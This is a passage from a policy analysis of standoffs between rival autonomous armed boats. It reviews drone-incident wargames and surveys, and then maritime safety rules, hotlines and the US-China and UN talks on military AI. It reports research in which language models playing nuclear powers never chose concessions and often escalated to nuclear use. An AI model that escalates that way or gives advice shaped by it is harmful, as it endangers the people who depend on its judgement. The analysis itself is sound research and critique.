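Two incidents on the Turkish border in 2015 came close to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia publicly ignored the incident and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg introduces his argument with these incidents. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was not only crewed but also the second Russian aircraft lost in two months.

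He also contrasts two losses of US surveillance aircraft. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot one down in 1969, and the United States responded with a huge military mobilisation. After Iran shot down an uncrewed Global Hawk in 2019, the United States responded only with cyberattacks. The drone had cost about $130 million, but President Trump said that a man aboard "would have made a big, big difference".

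China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone in December 2016 looks most like a naval standoff. A Chinese navy crew took the unarmed glider from the South China Sea while the American ship operating it was nearby. Washington protested and demanded it back, the reaction Leys called muted, and China returned it five days later.

The case is mildly encouraging for human fallback, because people had days to settle the matter and did so without force. But the glider was unarmed, so nothing on the American side could open fire by mistake while the diplomats talked, whereas each of the two boats has a gun and a rule to fire back. China also returned the drone quickly, which left Washington with little to retaliate for.

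Governments do send drones to dangerous places. Lin-Greenberg notes that China flies them over contested parts of the East and South China Seas and that the United States has sent them to the Baltics. These examples count against the possibility that drone incidents look calm only because governments send drones where little is at stake. Governments may still prefer crews for their most important missions, however.

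### Threats that leave the decision to a computer

Precommitment theory predicts that a rival will back down once it believes a machine has removed the other side's choice. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this on the British public and Members of Parliament. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

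All participants first read a vague version of the warning and answered questions about it, then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. An explicit threat of either kind raised that share to 56% and lowered support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line was 20% with automation and 10.9% without it.

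The first survey's result may be partly due to its wording, which said outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey, of about 1,060 people, in February 2024 and a third survey, of 117 MPs, that October. They describe the evidence on automation across the three surveys as "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, but the MPs did not.

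The survey respondents read that British and US intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. If State A tried to win a naval standoff this way, State B's officers would have no such assurance about the software on State A's boat. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the threat.

The demand would also differ, because State B would have to turn its boat round and leave, whereas the British respondents could comply by refraining from an action. Schwartz and Horowitz note that forcing an opponent to act is generally harder than deterring it from acting, because everyone can see the opponent give in.

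Even with these advantages, explicit threats changed only some minds, and nearly half of the public still supported crossing the line. The threats also made people see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending, so a state that won one confrontation through such threats might face a better-armed rival in the next.

### When players don't know the rival's AI

Not knowing what software controls a rival's boat might make officers more cautious or more aggressive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two exercises from early 2023 on a related question. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival that had a maritime dispute with Green's ally.

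CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group had an estimate of Purple's AI capability, while the other knew only that it was uncertain. Everything else was the same. Unknown to the players, Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in every round.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. Nobody relied on military options alone, and more than 60% of each group combined several kinds of pressure. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises more dangerous.

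Twenty-nine people is a small sample for that conclusion. If they were split evenly into two groups and given a yes-or-no choice, the exercise would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' answers were at least about as far apart as 25% and 75% saying yes. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is also weak evidence about a weapon that can fire by itself, because the AI in the scenario helped people process information and make decisions.

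The discussions showed that the group without the estimate did more to contact Purple directly and proposed sending surveillance to find out how Purple used AI. Some players then worried that Purple's software would misclassify the surveillance as preparation for an attack.

Purple later struck its neighbour, killing up to 20 of the neighbour's personnel and four of Green's advisers. Players then had to choose which part of Purple's command network to target. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only after fighting has begun. An attack that blinds the rival's network might trigger an automatic nuclear response. If CSIS is right, not understanding the other boat's software would do the most harm after the first shot, when an operator has the least time to learn about it.

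### Language models as national leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran wargames with no human players. Language models, which are AI programs that produce text, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action before seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation also had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

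Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on a battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Ending a deadlock requires one side to give way, so the lack of concessions would be troubling if autonomous weapons behaved the same way.

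Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight with one. Its typical peak escalation on Payne's scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack). Half of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and two ended with nuclear strikes on the final turn.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but it had already moved so far up the escalation scale that a single simulated accident led to all-out nuclear war.

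Payne warns that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. GPT-5.2's deadline games included a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, while its open-ended games dealt with alliances and shifts in power. A leader might reasonably take greater risks to avoid being overthrown, even without a time limit.

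The pattern is still worth testing on people, because fuel gives the two boats a deadline. In the war-of-attrition model, a side that knows it will run out first should leave at once. In Payne's games, language models that faced defeat at a deadline sometimes gambled on a nuclear attack instead. If officers behaved more like the language models, the last hour before the fuel ran out would be the most dangerous.

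League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reported much calmer games. The analysts, from the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put language models in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

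League and Dawson suspect that the rules of a game may cause the escalation more than the models do. Their evidence is thin because they ran each version only a few times. In their games, unlike Payne's, the models set their own aims at first and could write any move they liked, and League and Dawson say they don't know which of these changes mattered.

The goal matters for the boats too, whatever software controls them. An order to hold position until the other boat leaves requires the encounter to end on one side's terms, so it would leave less room to withdraw than an order to observe and report.

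None of this is good evidence about how a weapon's controller would behave. A boat's controller receives sensor readings and sends out speeds, headings and perhaps permission to fire, many times a minute. It doesn't choose among diplomatic options or write about its reputation. The two boats follow three fixed rules, so their behaviour in a standoff is already known. A language model asked to play a president draws on patterns in what people have written about crises, and may just repeat them. When League and Dawson had models play Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

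More games would not solve this problem, because a thousand runs of one model precisely measure that model, including its biases. An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargame data are "fundamentally, human data", shaped by players' careers and cultures. League and Dawson reply that machines are worth studying as players in their own right, since people and AI may soon make strategic decisions together. On that view, Payne's results matter most for an operator who asks a language model for advice during the wait. If the model's advice became more aggressive as a deadline approached, it could undo the benefit of having a person decide.

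A 2024 experiment gave language models and human experts the same fictional US-China crisis. Payne says it found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, although the two groups' answers also agreed in many respects. The experiment tested older models and now matters mainly as an early attempt at the human comparison that Payne's tournament lacks.

### Who is at risk, who decides and how fast

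The studies appear to disagree about whether machines make crises more dangerous, but they changed different things.

| Study | Size | Who or what was at risk | Who decided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | One game | Uncrewed craft, then crews | People and machines | Some decisions at machine speed |
| Lin-Greenberg | 7 games with 28 people, and a survey of 158 | A drone or a crew of four | People | 30 minutes in the games |
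| Schwartz and Horowitz | Three surveys of about 2,000 people in all | Britain and other European countries | People, facing a leader or a computer | Not varied |
| CSIS | Two exercises with 29 people | An ally's forces, then both countries' | People | Three rounds |
| Payne | 21 games, no people | Whole countries | Language models | Turns, with a deadline in 12 games |

Lin-Greenberg held the decision-makers and the time constant, changed who was at risk, and found that people respond less violently when they lose a machine rather than people. This result is the most convincing of the group because he used random assignment, and a separate survey and several real incidents support the same conclusion.

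The evidence on whether it matters if a person or a machine decides is weaker. Schwartz and Horowitz varied whether a person or a computer would carry out a threat, but they measured what the people being threatened believed, not what a computer would do. In RAND's wargame, machines made some of the decisions, but the countries also had different forces and aims, so it is unclear how much of the escalation the machines caused.

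Speed matters most for the time budget, but the studies reveal least about it. None of them varied only the number of minutes people had to respond to the same crisis. Payne came closest, but he changed the scenario along with the deadline and had no human participants. Fast machines may well cause escalation in a runaway exchange, where simple arithmetic supports the claim. For a deadlock, these studies do not show whether a five-minute wait is safer than a 30-minute one.

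The results also depend on who is nearby. An encounter between two uncrewed boats with human operators resembles the one faced by Lin-Greenberg's drone teams, who had lost equipment and had time to talk. Once State B sends a crewed warship, the encounter starts to resemble the later part of the RAND game. An operator who answers before the warship arrives makes a less dangerous decision than one who gives the same order afterwards.

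### The case that none of them tested

No participant in these studies had to resolve a deadlock between two autonomous weapons, and most of the designs could not have produced one. Lin-Greenberg's crisis began after a missile had hit its target. CSIS scripted the rival to escalate every time, so no standoff could settle down. Tarraf and colleagues studied ground battles, where the remotely operated and autonomous vehicles were there to fight.

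The closest case to a standoff was one of Payne's open-ended games, in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. For 40 turns neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, while one of them slowly lost territory. The game then reached its turn limit, and one side won under Payne's scoring. No person was available to break the stalemate, so the game provides no evidence about what an operator would have done.

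A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Two teams would each have a stuck boat and a set of standing orders. An operator would have to wait 5 or 30 minutes, chosen at random, before sending an instruction. Meanwhile, officials on both sides could send warships, make speeches or open fire. The researchers would count how often somebody escalated before the instruction arrived.

The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If the true rates of escalation were 10% and 45%, as in the earlier model with λ at 0.02, researchers would need roughly 25 games at each delay for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two teams of four in every game, they would have to fill about 400 places, whereas Lin-Greenberg's games had 28 participants. Language models could fill those places within hours, but the experiment would then measure the models' behavior rather than that of naval officers.

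## Signals, hotlines and rules between rival militaries

Every standoff has two chains of command. State A's operator may answer her boat's request within minutes, but State B's officers still have to work out what her order means, and they may be about to send an order of their own. People on both sides need a way to talk, so that each side can find out whether the other is about to move. They also need a way to signal intent without talking, such as a light or a radio message with an agreed meaning, and a shared rule for who moves, so that fewer encounters turn into standoffs.

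Signals, hotlines and rules agreed between rival militaries are called confidence-building measures. These are practices, short of arms control, that make military behaviour easier to predict or explain. Even a phone call could help in a standoff between two autonomous boats. Without one, both operators might order their boats to leave, each unaware that the other had done the same. If they could speak, they could agree to leave together, or that one would leave this time and the other next time.

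### Rules written for crews

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It requires ships to keep well clear of each other, forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, and provides for standard signals and regular meetings between the navies. According to CNAS, the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe. Soviet warships were still "shouldering" US ships, or pushing against them, in the 1980s.

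The ban on aiming rules out one act that a rival could easily misread. An uncrewed boat could break the ban by accident. Many remotely operated guns have their camera on the gun mount, so an operator who turns the camera for a better look also points the gun.

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as COLREGS, apply to warships as well as merchant ships. They determine which vessel must give way when two are passing, but not whether either may remain in the area. They also require a constant lookout by sight and hearing. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* lists round-the-clock lookouts among the precautions in existing rules that an uncrewed vessel by definition cannot take. A navy could argue that cameras and microphones count as a lookout, but after a collision its rival would have strong reason to disagree.

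Navies around the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, drew up the voluntary 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It gives captains standard phrases and signals for telling another ship what they are about to do, and the US–China memoranda on air and maritime safety refer to it for guidance. According to CNAS, CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft but would probably need an update to deal with fully autonomous ones, and covering uncrewed surface ships would take new agreements or amendments to existing ones.

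All of this depends on someone on the bridge hearing and understanding the signal. If a State B warship radios State A's uncrewed boat, the boat could pass the call to its operator by satellite, but not if State B is jamming the link.

### The collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of a US MQ-9 Reaper, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The fighter then struck the Reaper, which crashed. Russia denied that its fighter had touched the drone. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the fighter's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew.

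Closing this gap might not have saved the aircraft. CNAS thinks confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the collision, because states can break agreements if they want to. That argument is convincing for the harassment, since dumping fuel in front of another aircraft is deliberate, but less so for the impact, which also endangered the Russian pilot and which he may not have intended. A rule that clearly covered drones would at least have given his commanders a reason to forbid such close passes.

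### A South China Sea exercise

Tom Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine commander, wrote the CNAS study in 2024 to find rules that might prevent such incidents between the United States and China. He drafted several options, from a statement by the US alone to a long negotiation with Beijing. He and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, then tested them with experts in a tabletop exercise.

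Breaking Defense describes an exercise set six years in the future, in which China was pushing into waters and airspace that the Philippines disputed, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support its ally. Both powers had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft there. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them.

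According to the study, the rules are less likely to hold in a crisis that is already serious. Either side might set them aside because an uncrewed craft is useful as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step between doing nothing and risking lives. Shooting down a drone sends a warning with less risk than shooting down a crewed aircraft, so a government may not want a rule that forbids it.

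This was one exercise, and the person who convened the experts had also written the proposals. It helps show how informed people reason about such rules, but it can't show how many incidents the rules would prevent.

### What the study proposes

CNAS recommends starting with a US declaration, alongside similar ones by allies that have signed up to CUES, such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. Small changes to the existing US–China agreements would follow, and then a fuller set of measures. Four of CNAS's ideas apply directly to the two boats.

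Working frequencies are agreed radio channels that people aboard a crewed ship could use to communicate with an uncrewed one. They would let State B's captain ask someone about a drifting boat before he decides it is attacking him. They would help less when both boats are uncrewed, unless the operators on the two shores could also use the channels.

Standard signals would give certain lights, markings or broadcasts a fixed meaning. For example, a boat could show one light pattern when it was holding its position and another when it was about to leave. State B's officers would then learn of a withdrawal as it began, without having to infer it from the boat's movements.

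The study also calls for a way for a craft to show that its owner has lost control of it. COLREGS already has a similar signal for a vessel "not under command", which shows two red lights, one above the other, when exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. A boat that has lost its link but can still steer itself does not clearly fit that description, so it would probably need its own signal. State B could then avoid mistaking the boat's next move for a fresh order from State A. But the signal would also confirm to State B that its jamming had worked, and State A could show it falsely to disown a deliberate move.

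Exclusion zones are areas that armed uncrewed craft from either side would stay out of. The craft would not meet inside a zone, so there would be no deadlock there to resolve. The governments could agree on a zone without settling who owns the water, if both stated in writing that it did not affect their claims. But the state with the closer coast could fill the zone with crewed ships more easily than its rival could, and the rival would probably realize this before signing.

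Another proposal would protect operators' ability to take control of uncrewed craft. Each side would avoid interfering with the other's control and communication systems or navigation sensors, which would rule out jamming an operator's link. However, either side could exempt uncrewed craft, at any time and for as long as it needed, from every measure on the list except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This exemption makes the package easier to sign, but it also means the protection could lapse on the first day of a crisis.

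### What a rival can check

Rivals who distrust each other will suspect cheating on anything they cannot check. CNAS therefore recommends limiting agreements to things each side can verify, and it sorts them as follows.

| A rival can often check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Whether a craft carries visible weapons, and of what type | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
| Its position, speed and course | How many uncrewed craft are in the area |
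| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters | Its rules for an emergency, including when it would fire |
| Its lights and markings | Whether it is autonomous or under remote control |
| What it broadcasts by voice or data | Which state owns it, or whether a company runs it for a state |
| | How its government would react to losing it |

Autonomy is on the second list because it depends mostly on software. A boat can run in either mode with the same hull and antennas. Its radio traffic doesn't show which mode it is in either, since an autonomous boat may also report its position and receive orders. Even if State B could confirm that a person was steering at noon, the operator could switch the boat to autonomous mode a minute later.

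This limits what a standard signal could achieve. If the two sides agreed on a blue light to mean "autonomous", State B could see whether the light was on but could not tell whether the system was actually operating autonomously.

Firing rules are also hidden because they apply to situations that seldom arise. Suppose State A's boat fires on anything that comes within 50 metres. State B could watch it pass other vessels at 100 metres a thousand times without learning the rule. To discover it by observation, State B would have to send a craft inside 50 metres and lose it. Putting a human in the loop does not make the rule visible, because a rival can't see an operator's orders or training any better than it can see a program.

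State A could let inspectors read the code, but they would also learn how to defeat the boat. It could instead give State B a digital fingerprint of the program, a short number calculated from the code that changes if the code is altered. Inspectors could later board the boat and compare fingerprints. A match would show that the program was the same, but not what it did, and State A could load a different one after the inspectors left.

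A better approach is to make promises about movement instead of software. Radar can check a promise to stay at least a kilometre from the other side's boat, but nobody can check in advance a promise not to fire first. The two boats would still get stuck under a distance rule, since each could wait a kilometre away, but they would be much less likely to collide.

Inspections would be hard to negotiate with China in any case. According to CNAS, Beijing tends to think verification favours the stronger side, and some Chinese experts believe the United States misused it against the Soviet Union. Beijing also tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments hope verification will build trust. China prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, which is a reason to put rules about observable behaviour into a regional code like CUES.

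### Why rivals stop answering

The main objection to hotlines is that a state can refuse to answer when a call matters most. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. CNAS thinks Beijing treats military links as a reward for good behaviour rather than a tool for times when relations are bad. If so, State A's officers should plan as if nobody will answer.

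Written agreements have a similar weakness. India and China had several agreements limiting military forces along their disputed border, yet their soldiers fought a series of deadly clashes there from 2020 onwards. CNAS suggests that the agreements may still have saved lives, since the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. But some Indians now see the agreements as almost meaningless because both sides regularly break them. In a crisis, one side may also treat the other's breach as a justification for escalating.

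Shugart replies that a state benefits from good rules even if its rival has none. He told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration might also put pressure on China to behave more predictably. The article compares the situation to driving, where a careful driver can still be hit by a reckless one but has fewer accidents overall. If each side's boats cause two dangerous incidents a year and State A halves its share, the total falls from four to three even if State B changes nothing.

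The reply works well for lights, broadcasts and radio channels, which require little of State A and which State B can't easily exploit, but less well for a rule to give way, which a rival would soon learn to exploit. State A could sensibly declare now that its boats will signal before they move and will not point their guns at passing vessels, but it would want something in return before declaring that they will leave.

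### From an AI hotline to a promise about human control

Washington and Beijing started or revived several channels in 2026. Officials from the two defence ministries held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News reports that they discussed further channels and faster exchange of information, and that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. In August, the US commander in the Pacific and the head of China's Eastern Theater Command met in person, the first such talks in two years. Commanders at this level could probably do more than presidents to end a deadlock between two boats, since they can order a boat to move and are easier to reach by phone.

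The US-China channel for AI incidents is a separate project. US officials announced plans for an incident line before the Washington summit between President Trump and President Xi, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. China's foreign ministry then said that the two leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

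Nobody has said publicly whether an "AI incident" would include a standoff between two armed boats. The examples in news coverage are mostly civilian, such as AI programs that break into another country's computers. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, said the real questions were how the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line. The second question matters more for the boats, because a technology official could perhaps explain a software fault but could not order the navy to withdraw.

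Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue also held its own session that month.

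Even as Bessent described it, the promise may not cover the two boats. He referred to "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, and a patrol boat returning fire after a stray shot is hardly a major action, though it could lead to one. A rival also cannot check whether a person or a program made the decision, so it cannot verify that the promise is being kept. The promise may still be useful because officers on both sides can cite it when they argue for keeping operators in place.

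### A code for cargo ships

Merchant shipping is further ahead. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first global code for autonomous ships, which governments have been able to apply voluntarily since 1 July. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), the IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. When the CNAS study came out in early 2024, the IMO was planning for binding rules to take effect in 2028.

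IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) defines two terms that correspond to parts of human fallback. "Override" means taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. A "fallback state" is a condition, fixed beforehand, that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within the limits of its design and operation. A deadlock might not trigger this state, because a boat sitting still in calm water with a working radio is probably well within those limits, even though it cannot finish its task.

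The International Maritime Organization's non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships covers cargo ships and expressly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. It also incorporates the COLREGS collision rules by reference, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*. If an autonomous freighter sailed past two rival navies' autonomous boats, the code would apply to the freighter but not to the boats.

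A navy could still borrow from the code for autonomous ships, and CNAS expects new rules to gain acceptance more easily when they grow out of existing ones. But Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, pointed out that a late draft of the code requires human oversight and control while defining an autonomous function as one that needs no human intervention. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under both provisions. Human fallback might satisfy both if governments accept that a person who steps in only on request is exercising oversight.

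### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed that a group of government experts should develop an international instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.

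The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before.

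The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The General Assembly can act by a two-thirds majority, but SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect.

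A binding treaty might also do little about deadlocks. The convention belongs to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and aims mainly to protect civilians and limit suffering. It may not address two boats that sit in disputed water in peacetime with orders not to fire first, because neither is attacking anyone. SIPRI reports complaints that the expert group concentrates on this law and gives too little attention to unintended escalation and strategic stability.

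The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which comes closer to addressing the problem. But each of the two boats follows three simple rules and would probably be judged predictable if tested alone. The experts would have to consider what happens when two such weapons meet, and the two governments would still need to agree on which boat moves.
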